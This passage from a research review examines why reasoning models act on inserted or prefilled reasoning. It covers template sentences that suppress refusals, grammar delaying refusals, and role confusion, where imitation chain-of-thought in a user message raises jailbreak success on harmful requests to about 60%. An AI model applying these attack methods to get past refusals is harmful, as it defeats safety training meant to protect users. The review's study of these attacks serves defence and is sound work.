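Earlier work had found that this reliably disables refusal in chat models without a chain of thought, with little harm to their other abilities. It was less reliable in the reasoning models. On 24 prompts that all four models had always refused, mean compliance scores rose to between 0.29 and 0.89, depending on the model and on which tokens the researchers used to find the direction. Scores on harmless reasoning tests typically fell by 5% to 30% of their original value. If opening words worked simply by turning off a single internal mechanism for refusal, the intervention would probably have disabled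 refusal more consistently and harmed reasoning less.

### Refusals that depend on a particular sentence

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether sentence structure can override meaning. They defined a syntactic template as a sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, name, verb. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on facts from Wikipedia, always putting each kind of fact, such as a person's occupation or a book's author, in its own template. Then they changed the wording of the test questions.

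The largest instruction-tuned model, with 13 billion parameters, got 94% right with the original wording, 93% with synonyms, and 93% with antonyms, even though antonyms should have spoiled the question. When the researchers used a template from another kind of fact, accuracy with the original wording fell to 40%, so the model was clearly relying on structure. But when they filled the right template with random words, accuracy was only 13%, so the structure had little effect without sensible words in it.

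Shaib and colleagues next tested refusals by giving OLMo-2-7B-Instruct 1,000 harmful requests. It refused about 40% of them. They then added a sentence before each request, taken from a training task that involved either explaining an answer step by step or doing mathematics. The table shows how often the model refused.

| Version of the added sentence | Structure | Meaning | Refusals, step-by-step sentence | Refusals, mathematics sentence |
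|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 40.0% | 39.9% |
| Exact wording | Same | Same | 2.5% | 48.1% |
| Synonyms | Same | Same | 35.7% | 25.1% |
| Antonyms | Same | Changed | 19.5% | 18.9% |
| Random words | Same | Lost | 21.5% | 44.9% |
| Paraphrase | Changed | Same | 34.9% | 54.5% |

Only the exact wording of the step-by-step sentence nearly eliminated refusals. The first four versions should have worked about equally well if structure were responsible, and the synonyms and the paraphrase should have worked about as well as the original if meaning were. The result supports a narrow version of the wording view, in which the model responds to a familiar string of words, perhaps because that string introduced tasks in training where refusals didn't occur.

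The effect may be specific to that one sentence, since the mathematics sentence in its exact wording made refusals more common. The antonyms and random words also lowered refusals more than the synonyms did, which is hard to explain. Shaib and colleagues did not test reasoning models, and they put the sentence in the user's message rather than in the model's reasoning. A sentence that sets a task also gives the model no claim to adopt, unlike a passage that argues for a conclusion.

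### Grammar delays a refusal

Priming from wording could matter most in the middle of a sentence, where grammar narrows the choice of next words. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues examined such a case in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They broke the model's activations into features, patterns that tend to correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced which features promoted each word.

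The researchers used a prompt that disguised a dangerous request as a word puzzle. The model solved the puzzle and began to comply, then refused at the start of its second sentence. At first it assembled the hidden word from separate letters without representing what the user was asking for. After it had restated the request in its own words, the features for that request were about 80% as strong as for an undisguised version. Yet it had only about a 5% chance of refusing at that point. Slightly later, about 30% of its continuations still evaded the request. After one more word, it almost always kept complying until the sentence or clause ended. The refusal came when features for harmful requests combined with features that respond to the start of a new sentence.

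This is stronger evidence than a change in compliance rates because it shows that the model represents the request and continues anyway. The researchers attribute the delay to grammar and self-consistency. Only grammar is clearly a matter of wording, since self-consistency can also mean staying consistent with the text's meaning.

They also tested the role of the new sentence by setting its features to zero. When they held attention patterns fixed, the model mostly refused directly, without first writing a contrasting word such as "However". When they let attention change too, the model continued to comply. They concluded that the sentence boundary matters, but the key step depends on attention, which their graphs don't show.

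The same pressure can work in favour of a refusal. In Chen and Lindsey (2025, *Circuits Updates*), the model received a harmless question about how to detect a dangerous object, with the object's name spelled out letter by letter. It began to refuse and finished the sentence by declining to help create the object, though nobody had asked it to. When the researchers suppressed the features for refusing, the model completed the sentence with an accurate description of the question. They present the result as preliminary, but it is a clear example of a sentence's opening words determining a false claim.

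Both studies examined only a few prompts in one model, and the effect they describe is brief. Grammar can constrain what a model writes up to the next full stop, so it may well help a prefill that breaks off mid-sentence. But a reasoning-prefix attack has to influence the rest of the chain and then the answer, often over many sentences. The grammatical pressure eases at the end of each sentence, so something else has to sustain the attack's influence.

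### How much the first words settle

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, inserted short phrases about safety at the start of the reasoning in two DeepSeek distilled models. A single word reduced the attack success rate on harmful requests from 49.2% to 20.1% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 37.4% to 4.5% in the 8-billion-parameter model. An eight-token sentence reduced it less, to 24.6% and 10.5%. A single noun makes no claim, so lexical priming explains this result more easily than semantic commitment does. But all the inserted phrases were about safety, so the experiment doesn't rule out that an unrelated word would also have helped by replacing the model's usual opening.

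Without a supplied prefix, the same models began the vast majority of their reasoning chains with "Okay" or "Alright", whether they later refused or complied. The natural first word is therefore a poor predictor of the outcome. To measure this, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, trained two kinds of probe to predict whether four open reasoning models would refuse. One used the text of the first reasoning token, and the other used the model's activations at that token.

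Each probe's score is how often it would rank a refused case above a complied one, where 0.5 is chance. On harmful and harmless prompts together, probes using the text scored between 0.50 and 0.60, and probes using the activations scored between 0.90 and 0.97. The signal in the activations appeared near the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. For most prompts, then, the request largely determines whether the model refuses, and the first word of the reasoning adds little.

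Ri and colleagues also found that the outcome rarely changed after the first 20% of a chain, even in GPT-OSS-20B. Yamaguchi and colleagues found a gradual pattern in the same model, but they deliberately chose prompts on which the chains disagreed, while Ri and colleagues used a broad set that included many prompts the model would treat the same way every time. Wording can affect the outcome most on prompts where the model's response varies.

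An inserted passage can also change outcomes that the model's own reasoning would not have changed. Ri and colleagues tested an existing defence that places a short safety reminder at the start of the reasoning. In Olmo-3-7B-Think, it cut compliance with harmful prompts from 70.6% to 30.7%, but it also raised refusals of harmless prompts from 21.2% to 49.1%. If the model had used the reminder to examine each request, it should have become better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones. Priming would explain why it refused more of both, though a model that took the reminder as a general instruction to be careful might do the same. In GPT-OSS-20B, both rates changed by only about four percentage points.

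Training on stock phrases has had weaker effects. Tomar, Nakov and Wang (2026), in *How Does Prefix Matter in Reasoning Model Tuning?*, fine-tuned three DeepSeek distilled models on data in which 0%, 25%, 50% or 100% of the examples included an introductory sentence promising careful or safe reasoning. On the two benchmarks of adversarial and harmful requests where they report the clearest gains, the two larger models' best scores were about 4 to 7 points higher than when trained without the sentences. The smallest model's scores barely changed. Each benchmark had only about 200 test items, so gains of this size could be due to chance.

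Tomar and colleagues also added the word "revised" to the introductory sentences in the mathematics data, and report that it stabilised reasoning. But on their main test of school mathematics, the word had no consistent effect on accuracy, which was higher with it in four of nine comparisons and lower in five.

Even where wording has a large effect, the model may still be responding to meaning. Adding "not" reverses a claim, and naming the person who asks can change what a sentence implies about the task, so the number of changed words is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. The result from Shaib and colleagues is harder to explain this way, because the synonyms and the paraphrase were supposed to keep the meaning and still lost most of the effect. Rewording can also remove a style that the model recognises as its own, which is how Ye and colleagues interpret their rewording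 experiment.

Yang and colleagues give another reason not to treat the words themselves as the cause. They trained a single artificial token, starting from the model's representation of the word "Safety" and adjusting it until the model reasoned safely. The trained token no longer corresponded to any word, yet placing it at the start of the reasoning cut the attack success rate to 4.8% in the 7-billion-parameter model and 2.2% in the 8-billion-parameter one, lower than with any of the written phrases. A similar token trained for the front of the prompt did not reduce the rate at all. In this experiment, the effect depended on the internal state in which the model began to reason, and a particular word was only one way to produce that state.

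## The view that the model commits to what the text says

Semantic commitment could explain how an inserted passage changes an answer many sentences later, if the model takes a claim or a decision from the passage and carries it forward. Grammar can't explain an effect that far from the passage.

### Three grades of commitment

Evidence that a model has taken in a passage is easy to mistake for evidence that it is committed to what the passage says. Separating three grades of commitment (availability, action and persistence) helps avoid this mistake.

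Availability means that later steps can use the passage's content. A researcher could test for this by asking the model which drink is preferred in the passage about tea, or by changing the drink and checking whether anything later changes too. This requirement is easy to meet because the passage stays in the context window, so even a model that rejects it outright can report its content.

Action means that the model's answer follows the passage's conclusion. The model picks tea after a passage that argues for tea, and cocoa after a similar passage that argues for cocoa. A reasoning-prefix attack needs only this to succeed.

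Persistence means that the model keeps to the conclusion under pressure, such as a reworded passage, an interruption with unrelated text, or a challenge to reconsider. These pressures can give different results. A model might still choose tea after a paraphrase but drop it as soon as the user asks whether it is sure. Semantic commitment, as defined earlier, requires the model's action to survive rewording but not a challenge.

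None of the grades amounts to belief. An actor can follow a character's reasoning to its conclusion, even through interruptions, without sharing the character's views. The experiments below measure which answers models give, how confidently they predict the next word, and whether they disown a piece of text, so concluding that a model believes the inserted passage requires a further argument.

### Models choose a topic before they write

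If models form plans about content, an inserted passage could replace or redirect those plans. G. and Lindsey looked for such plans with eight vague prompts, such as a request to think of a food and explain why it is interesting. They sampled 50 replies to each prompt from a model trained as an assistant and from its base model. For every prompt, the assistant model's replies covered fewer topics than the base model's, and the most common topic made up a larger share of the replies. The researchers conclude that the assistant model settles on a topic before it writes the first token.

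They then tested what happens when a prefill breaks the plan. They took the first few words of the model's own answer to a specific prompt, such as one about haggis, and placed them after either that prompt or the vague prompt about food. They again measured entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, in units called nats. Entropy is higher when the model spreads its probability over more of the possible next tokens. For example, it is about 0.69 nats if "tea" and "coffee" each have a probability of 50%, and about 0.06 nats if "tea" has 99% and "coffee" has 1%.

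In all eight domains, the assistant model's entropy over the following text was higher when the prefill came after the vague prompt, where the model would probably have chosen another topic. The base model showed the opposite pattern. The same prefill therefore had a different effect depending on what the model had been about to write, which is hard to explain by wording alone.

This is decent evidence that content matters, but the two conditions also had different prompts, and a vague prompt could raise entropy by itself because it allows more varied answers. The base model's results are evidence against this explanation but don't rule it out, because training as an assistant may change how a model responds to vague prompts. The higher entropy also suggests that the model was less certain when continuing the foreign topic than when continuing its own, so an inserted passage may not fully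 replace a plan.

### Low entropy could come from familiar words

G. and Lindsey report that models trained as assistants have three to four times lower entropy on on-policy text than on off-policy text. The gap was much larger in one comparison, where Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on web pages, about the uncertainty of choosing among six equally likely tokens. But web pages differ from chat replies in subject and format as well as authorship. When models read answers to the same set of prompts, the advantage for their own text was close to zero at about 2 billion parameters and between 0.1 and 0.4 nats at about 70 billion.

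Low entropy might mean that the model is following a plan and knows where its text is going. It might also mean only that the words are familiar. To examine this, the researchers added single tokens to fixed contexts and measured how the entropy changed, from H before the token to H′ after it. They compared this with the token's surprise, S = −ln p, where p is the probability that the model had given that token. The results roughly followed a straight line:

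(H′ − H)/H ≈ a(S − H)/H + β

On average, a token sampled from the model's own probabilities has surprise H, so S − H is how much more surprising the token was than expected. The slope a was similar in the base model and the assistant model, with or without chat formatting. In each case, a surprising token made the model less certain about what came next, and an unsurprising one made it more certain. The researchers also found patterns in the activations that track surprise, and pushing the activations towards high surprise raised entropy.

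A model's own words are usually predictable to it, so a long run of them could lower entropy regardless of their meaning. That explanation is incomplete, because β was strongly negative under chat formatting and near zero without it. In a chat, entropy fell even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected. Training clearly contributes, since in OLMo-3-32B the advantage for the model's own text first appeared after supervised fine-tuning, and only under the assistant tag. Later training stages extended it to text under the user tag and text without tags.

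Experiments with characters also suggest that familiarity lowers entropy. Entropy was lowest when Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct both wrote and read a text as its default assistant character. It was slightly higher when the model did both as another character, such as a pirate, and higher still when it wrote as one character and read as another. G. and Lindsey suggest that entropy is lower when the text is more likely and when the model has had more training on similar text. Neither requires the model to be committed to a claim.

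Entropy is also a poor measure of how firmly a model holds a conclusion, because it measures only uncertainty about the next token. A model that has settled on tea may still have high entropy because there are many ways to phrase the reason. Its entropy may also be low partway through a stock phrase, before it has reached any verdict.

### The same mistake in two places

A more direct test is to see whether a model acts on a false conclusion that it could have corrected. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same mistake in either the user's message or the model's own turn, and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. Some questions were trivial, such as which letter comes after A. Others were school mathematics problems, with errors that another model had written into the solutions, and harder problems with errors that models had made by themselves. Tsui calls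 the difference between the two placements the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the mistake in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the mistake in the user's message)

A score of 0 means the placement made no difference, and a score of 1 means the model never recovered from a mistake in its own turn. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 65.2% of the school problems when the mistake was in the user's message and 1.9% when it was in the model's turn, which gives a blind spot of 0.97. The average blind spot over 14 open models without a chain of thought was 0.645.

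Tsui also tried adding a single word after the mistake to prompt the model to reconsider. The table gives the models' average accuracy.

| Where the mistake was | Trivial questions | School mathematics | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
| Model's turn | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Model's turn, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| Model's turn, followed by "But" | 92.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
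| Model's turn, followed by "However" | 89.7% | 60.2% | 43.8% |

The mistake had the same wording in both places, so lexical priming doesn't easily explain the large gap between the first two rows. The models usually corrected the same mistakes in the user's message, so ignorance doesn't explain it either. The results fit the view that models treat a conclusion in their own turn as settled.

However, they don't always show that the model acted on the conclusion. On the trivial questions, the inserted answer was already complete, so a model could fail just by ending its turn. Failing that way is weaker evidence of commitment than using a false step in further reasoning.

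The gap also fits role attribution. Tsui calculated the average difference between the models' activations in the two placements, and then subtracted that difference while a model processed a mistake in its own turn. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy on the school problems rose from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. The model was much more willing to correct the mistake when its activations looked more like those for a user's message. Commitment and role attribution may therefore be two steps in one process, in which the model first classes the text as its own and then holds to what it says. (Moving the mistake changed its position in the conversation as well as its role tag, so Tsui does not claim that the difference represents authorship.)

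The effect of "Wait" counts against any strong claim of persistence. The word doesn't indicate whether the answer is wrong, or why, yet it reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. It barely moved the activations in the direction that separates the two placements, so it probably did not work by making the text seem like somebody else's. Tsui suggests that models learn in pretraining that such words usually come before reconsideration. If so, a small change in wording undid most of the apparent commitment.

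Training can also remove much of the effect. In five common datasets for training models without a chain of thought, the median example contained no words like "Wait" or "However" that signal a correction. When Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 reasoning examples that included corrections, the blind spot shrank by 76.0%, although almost none of the examples were about mathematics. Models trained to reason had little or no blind spot.

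A reasoning model with almost no blind spot can still recover poorly from inserted mistakes. On the harder problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored 49.1% with the mistake in the user's message and 48.9% with the mistake in its own turn, so it was wrong about half the time in both cases.

The 64.5% figure applies to inserted mistakes and would be a misleading estimate of how often models overlook their own. Tsui also took errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models in a user's message. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these errors. The 64.5% figure is still relevant to reasoning-prefix attacks, because they also use inserted text.

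### Keeping to a visible answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured persistence more directly in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, gave it advice that supposedly came from another model, and then asked for a final answer. The model could see its first answer in half of the conditions, and a placeholder replaced it in the other half.

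The model changed its first answer in 13.1% of cases when that answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. It never changed a visible answer when the advice was blank. Its confidence in a visible answer was about 21 percentage points higher than that of an ideal reasoner who started with the same information. GPT-4o and o1-preview also changed their answers less often when their first answer was visible.

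A model might do this by copying the visible letter without considering the question. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues asked a model which of two numbers was even, a task it always got right, and replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model dropped the wrong answer in 74.5% of cases but changed a correct answer in only 8.8%, so it was comparing the answer with the question. This supports the view that content matters, but it also suggests that an inserted conclusion influences the model less when the model can easily check it, though it still kept an obviously false answer about a quarter of the time.

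Disagreement also weakened the commitment. Advice against the model's answer changed its confidence about 2.6 times as much as it should have when the answer was hidden, and about twice as much when it was visible. The model still changed its answer less often after such advice when the answer was visible (39.2% of cases) than when it was hidden (85.0%). These answers were single letters, so the experiment can't show whether several sentences of supporting reasoning would have made the model less likely to change its answer.

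### From ordinary judgements to harmful requests

Two attack studies give different impressions of how readily models act on inserted content. *Reasoning Hijacking* (Liu, Tang and Tung, 2026) found that false criteria for a judgement often changed models' verdicts more reliably than explicit instructions did, although one longer instruction-based attack sometimes worked better. *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* (Brůna, Bridges and Ek, 2026) found that inserted reasoning alone had almost no effect on whether three recent models complied with harmful requests.

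Safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, but it gives them little reason to question a plausible standard for an ordinary judgement, so a model may simply accept the standard. With a harmful request, the inserted reasoning is just as available to the model, but its refusal training can still stop it from acting on the conclusion. Experiments on arithmetic or drinks may therefore overstate how much a reasoning-prefix attack gains from commitment alone.

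### Acting on reasoning without endorsing it

A model can also act on reasoning it would reject if asked about it, as Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* They tested five DeepSeek distilled models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on four kinds of unhelpful reasoning: empty rambling, reasoning about an unrelated question, reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question, and reasoning about the right question that contained errors.

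In one task, the models read a question and a piece of reasoning and judged whether the reasoning was useful. The larger models almost always recognised when the reasoning was about an unrelated question, but all the models were poor at spotting errors. In the other task, the researchers inserted the same reasoning into the model's chain of thought and let the model continue. Accuracy fell for every kind of reasoning, by up to 92% of its original value.

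The researchers read 30 cases in which the largest model failed after a short passage about an unrelated question. In 28 of them, the model carried on with that question instead of returning to the user's. It stopped to reconsider at least once in 29 of the 30, but only to check a step within the irrelevant reasoning.

The judging task was easier because it specified what kind of fault to look for, while the other task gave no warning. But when the researchers added an instruction to find and correct mistakes, accuracy changed by no more than 5 percentage points. So the lack of a warning probably doesn't explain most of the difference.

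A cue to think again, placed at the end of the inserted reasoning, worked better than the instruction. It raised accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points for reasoning with errors and for complete reasoning about an altered question, and by 2 to 13 points for the other kinds. But even for the two kinds that improved most, accuracy was only about half of what the models achieved with no inserted reasoning. "Wait" was much more effective in Tsui's experiments, possibly because Tsui often inserted a short solution, whereas many of these passages were full chains of thought that ended in an answer. A model may be less likely to correct itself when the context already contains a long argument for the wrong conclusion. But the two studies used different models and questions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

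With short inserted passages about an unrelated question, the smallest model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest, although the largest was better at recognising that such passages were irrelevant. If models followed inserted reasoning because they judged it convincing, those better at recognising irrelevant passages should have followed bad reasoning less often.

Role attribution could also explain these results. Nearly all the inserted reasoning came from models in the same DeepSeek family, so it had a familiar style as well as a place in the chain of thought. The experiment shows that a passage's content can determine what a model works on next, but not whether the model would have followed the same content in an unfamiliar style.

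### When a model disowns the text

A model can also continue from inserted text and later deny that it meant it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Claude models saw a sentence and had to say the first word that came to mind, but their reply was prefilled with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When the user then asked whether they had meant to say it, they typically said they had not.

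Lindsey then changed the models' earlier activations without changing the conversation. To find a pattern for bread, Lindsey recorded a model's activations as it was about to talk about bread and subtracted its average activations for 100 other words. Adding this pattern while the model processed the original sentence, before the prefilled word, made the model more likely to say that it had meant to say "bread". The model sometimes also invented a reason why the word had come to mind.

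The experiment covered 50 pairs of sentences and words, and had two controls. In the first, Lindsey added the pattern for a different word, to check that simply disturbing the model did not cause the effect. In the second, Lindsey added the right pattern after the prefill, while the model was reading the question about whether it had meant the word, and this did not have a similar effect. The model seems to have compared the word with what it was representing beforehand, and accepted the word if the two matched.

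The visible text was identical in both cases, so its wording can't explain why the model accepted the word in one and disowned it in the other. This is good evidence that whether a model later accepts a piece of text can depend on content it represented earlier. But without the added pattern, the models usually did not accept a word they had not planned.

The effect was stronger in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 than in other Claude models. Lindsey used only one conversation format and describes introspection in these models as highly unreliable. Ordinary use doesn't add concepts directly to a model's activations, so it isn't clear how often the same comparison happens in normal conversations.

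G. and Lindsey made a similar comparison in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They told the model that there was a 50% chance that somebody else had written the start of its reply (a prefill), and asked it to answer a question and then say whether this had happened. When the model had a vague prompt about food and a prefill about haggis, it usually reported the prefill. The researchers then replaced the information the model had stored while reading the user's prompt with information from a prompt that asked about haggis. The probability that the model reported a prefill, which had been between 0.56 and 0.99 across five domains, fell below 0.01 in four of them and to 0.16 in the fifth.

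They could also produce false alarms. When the model had chosen its own topic and they replaced the stored information with information from a prompt about something else, the model wrongly reported a prefill. This happened in all eight domains for at least some timings of the change. In both directions, the change still worked when they made it after the model had finished its answer and was about to assess it. The model seems to make the comparison only when it has to report on its own text.

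This recognition does not use the mechanism that links surprise to entropy. The researchers split the effect of their change into the part along the activation patterns for surprise and entropy, and everything else. The surprise and entropy part did not change the model's verdict, and the rest reproduced the full effect. A model may therefore become less certain after a foreign prefill without being able to report why. A drop in certainty is not evidence that the model has detected the insertion in the way needed to disown it.

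In both sets of experiments, the prefill introduced a word or topic that the model would probably not have produced. A reasoning-prefix attack usually stays on the topic of the request and changes only the decision about how to respond. If the model compares only topics, it could treat such a passage as its own. If it also compares decisions, it might deny that the passage was its own when asked, but it may already have acted on the passage by then.

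## The view that style decides whose text the model takes it to be

In Tsui's experiments, models without a chain of thought usually corrected a mistake in a user's message but often left the same mistake uncorrected in their own turn. Developers intend role tags to make models treat their own text differently from other people's, but Ye and colleagues argue that the tags matter less than style. They argue that a model assigns a role to a text based on how it sounds, then trusts the text according to that role. A passage that sounds like the model's reasoning would then get the trust meant for the model's own conclusions, even if it came from a user's message or a web page. They call this role confusion.

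### How a role probe works

A classifier trained on a model's activations during real conversations may not show which role the model assigns to a text, because tags and style go together in those conversations. User messages tend to contain questions and reasoning tends to contain deliberation, so the classifier could learn to recognise style alone.

Ye and colleagues avoided this by starting with neutral text from web pages and similar sources, which has no natural role in a conversation. They made five copies of each passage and wrapped each copy in the tags of a different role (system, user, reasoning, answer or tool). For each model, they used 250 passages of 1,024 tokens, which gave 1,250 sequences, or about 1.28 million tokens. They then recorded the model's activations at every token except the tags. The five copies contain the same words, so any consistent difference between their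 activations must come from the tags.

They then trained a linear classifier, the role probe, for each layer of the model. For a token with activations h, the probability of role r is:

P(r | h) = exp(wᵣ · h + bᵣ) / Σₛ exp(wₛ · h + bₛ)

The weights w and constants b come from training, and the sum runs over all the roles, so the probabilities add up to 1. Ye and colleagues call the probability of the reasoning role "CoTness", and those of the other roles Userness, Assistantness, Toolness and Systemness. A CoTness of 85% means that a token's activations look much more like those that reasoning tags produce than like those that any other tags produce.

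In many reasoning models the answer comes after a block of reasoning, so a probe might learn that answers come later instead of learning what the answer tags do. To prevent this, the researchers put random filler text in the reasoning block and matching filler in front of the other copies. They accepted a probe only if it accurately identified roles in new neutral text and in real conversations, which were not part of its training.

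### One conversation, three sets of tags

The main demonstration uses a short conversation between a user and gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes. The researchers measured the model's middle layer while it processed the conversation with the correct tags, with no tags, and with everything inside one pair of user tags. The table gives the average scores for each kind of text.

| Tags | CoTness of the reasoning | Userness of the user's messages | Assistantness of the answers |
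|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85% | 74% | 96% |
| None | 83% | 75% | 92% |
| User tags around everything | 85% | 82% | 92% |

When user tags surrounded everything, the reasoning had a Userness of only 2%. The probe had learned only the effects of tags, yet it gave the same result when the tags were missing or wrong. Ye and colleagues conclude that reasoning tags and a reasoning style activate the same internal feature, and that the style activates it more strongly.

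They repeated the experiment on four open models, using user messages from 200 real conversations and answers that each model wrote itself. This time they compared the correct tags with tool tags around everything.

| Model | User's messages: Userness, correct tags | User's messages: Userness, tool tags | Answers: Assistantness, correct tags | Answers: Assistantness, tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
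| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 96.8% | 85.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 100.0% | 93.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 92.7% | 90.4% |

The tags lowered Userness by 3 to 12 points, but style had a larger effect. The pattern held in early and late layers too.

However, this replication did not measure CoTness. In a later write-up, Ye and colleagues explain that a linear probe could separate user text from answers in every model they tested, but could separate reasoning in fewer of them. They add that gpt-oss-20b separates all the roles unusually well. The finding that matters most for reasoning-prefix attacks, that a reasoning style outweighs a user tag, therefore comes from a single model.

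The model also seems to use position to identify system text, as it uses style to identify reasoning. When the researchers removed all the tags from a set of conversations and shuffled the turns, text near the start had a Systemness of almost 100%, regardless of its content. A genuine system prompt, with its tags intact, had a Systemness of only about 5% when it began at the 100th token.

The probe's probabilities must add up to 1, so it has no output for a passage with no role. When the researchers remove the tags, a high CoTness shows only that the activations are closer to the reasoning role than to the other roles, which is not enough to establish that the model has classed the text as its own reasoning.

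The model can also use a tag to predict what kind of text comes next. After a reasoning tag, gpt-oss-20b usually writes in clipped sentences, so its activations may partly represent a prediction that more clipped sentences will follow. A clipped passage could produce the same prediction without any tag. CoTness would then measure which style the model predicts rather than whose text it takes the passage to be, and the result would fit the priming account almost as well. Measuring CoTness in the middle layers probably reduces this problem, because next-token predictions are most prominent in later layers, but doesn't remove it.

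### What happens when the style goes

To connect roles with behavior, Ye and colleagues tested six OpenAI models on the 313 harmful requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark. The models complied with 0% to 4% of the plain requests. When the user's message also contained imitation reasoning that argued for compliance, the average attack success rate rose to about 60%. Rates were above 80% for o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models, and between 17% and 52% for the three GPT-5 models. Three models from other developers had rates of 74% to 92%.

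They then had another model reword each passage, keeping the argument but removing the features typical of the target model's reasoning. The average success rate fell from 61% to 10%, with a sharp drop in every model. In gpt-oss-20b, the passages' average CoTness fell from 79% to 29%, and their Userness rose from 3% to 63%. So the probe classed the original passages as reasoning and the reworded ones mostly as user text, although both were inside user tags. The original passages also had higher CoTness than the model's genuine reasoning, which averaged 68%. The researchers suggest that an imitation contains more of the typical features than genuine reasoning does.

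This result is a serious problem for semantic commitment as a complete explanation. If the models had acted only on the passages' meaning, the reworded versions should have worked about as well as the originals.

The researchers also removed one kind of feature at a time, in gpt-oss-20b only.

| What the rewording changed | CoTness | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79% | 61% |
| First-person plural pronouns | 75% | 58% |
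| The most typical word pair | 65% | 42% |
| The five most typical word pairs | 60% | 42% |
| Syntax | 42% | 26% |
| All typical features | 20% | 10% |

Two of these numbers differ from figures reported elsewhere in the paper, which gives a success rate above 80% for this model in the main experiment and a CoTness of 29% for fully reworded passages. Comparing the rows with each other is therefore safer than comparing them with results from other experiments.

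Turning the fragments into ordinary sentences reduced success by 35 points, while replacing the five most typical word pairs reduced it by 19. This difference counts against a purely lexical account, in which the words themselves should matter most. The effect of pronouns is too small to interpret, because a 3-point difference could easily be due to chance if each row covers all 313 requests.

But syntax is part of surface form too, so the table doesn't rule out priming altogether. Structural priming would lead the model to write more clipped sentences of its own. The model can refuse in that style as easily as comply, so structural priming alone doesn't explain why it complies. It could explain this only if the model had also learned to associate the style with compliance, much as Yamaguchi and colleagues suggested that their distilled models had learned to associate certain openings with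 certain outcomes.

Small changes in vocabulary still have a surprisingly large effect. Replacing a single word pair reduced success by 19 points, and replacing four more made no further difference. CoTness even depends on whether there is a space before a word. In gpt-oss-20b's format, reasoning begins directly after a tag, so its first word has no space before it. The tokenizer treats a word without that space as a different token from the same word in mid-sentence. Only the version without the space raised CoTness strongly.

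Even a careful rewording changes several things at once. The rewording model was told to avoid repetition, unusual terminology and unusual syntax. Stating a conclusion once is less insistent than repeating it, and replacing technical terms with everyday words can lose meaning. So some of the drop from 61% to 10% may come from a weaker statement of the same argument.

Rewording also changes how predictable the text is to the model. G. and Lindsey found that models' predictions of what comes next are less certain after text that is unlike their own. Familiar text may therefore influence a model more because it is predictable, without the model identifying whose text it is. Researchers could test this by comparing passages that differ in style but are equally predictable to the model.

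Charles Ye, posting as charlescye on the forum LessWrong, accepts the general point. He writes that the rewording "changes a lot of stuff simultaneously" and that this experiment is harder to interpret than the paper's other main test.

### Absurd reasons, and a condition nobody tested

Ye and colleagues tested whether the models check the argument in an inserted passage. They wrote imitation reasoning that cited invented rules allowing the model to comply because of some fact irrelevant to safety. The attacks succeeded an average of 60% of the time with these absurd justifications and 63% with plausible ones.

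This is good evidence that the attack doesn't work by persuasion, but weaker evidence for role confusion. The experiment varied the quality of the argument, but every passage still concluded that the model could comply. A model that adopts any confidently stated conclusion would produce the same two numbers, whether or not it took the passage for its own reasoning. So would a model that responds to words that signal permission, since both kinds of passage must have contained many of them.

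The table shows which combinations of style and conclusion the researchers tested. (They give the success rate for plausible reasons as 61% in one comparison and 63% in the other.)

| What the passage concludes | In the style of the model's reasoning | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| The model can comply, for plausible reasons | 61–63% | 10% |
| The model can comply, for absurd reasons | 60% | Not tested |
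| Nothing either way | Not tested | Not tested |
| The model should refuse | Not tested | Not tested |

The most useful condition still to test is a passage in the style of the model's reasoning that discusses the request without reaching a conclusion. If the attack's success rate stayed well above the 0% to 4% for plain requests, the style itself would be weakening refusals, since the model would have no conclusion to trust. If the rate fell to that level, the attack would need a conclusion as well as the style. This would support the account of Ye and colleagues, in which the style leads the model to trust the passage and the model then acts on its conclusion.

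Researchers would learn less from a passage whose conclusion favours refusal if they tested it only with harmful requests. The models refuse nearly all of those anyway, so a refusal would fit every explanation. Compliance would be informative, because it would mean that reasoning-style text weakens refusals even when its content supports refusing.

Harmless requests would better test the opposite conclusion. If role attribution is right, a passage arguing for refusal in the model's own style should make it refuse requests it would normally accept, and a plain version should do so less often. Ri and colleagues found that a safety reminder made one model refuse many more harmless prompts, but the reminder was in the model's own reasoning, and they did not compare styles. Testing every style with every conclusion would give a crossed design, which psychologists use to separate form from meaning.

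The result of the rewording holds despite these missing conditions. The original and reworded passages both concluded that the model could comply, so the conclusion alone can't explain the difference between 61% and 10%. The experiments show that style matters a great deal when the conclusion favours compliance, but not what effect it has otherwise.

### Does role confusion cause compliance?

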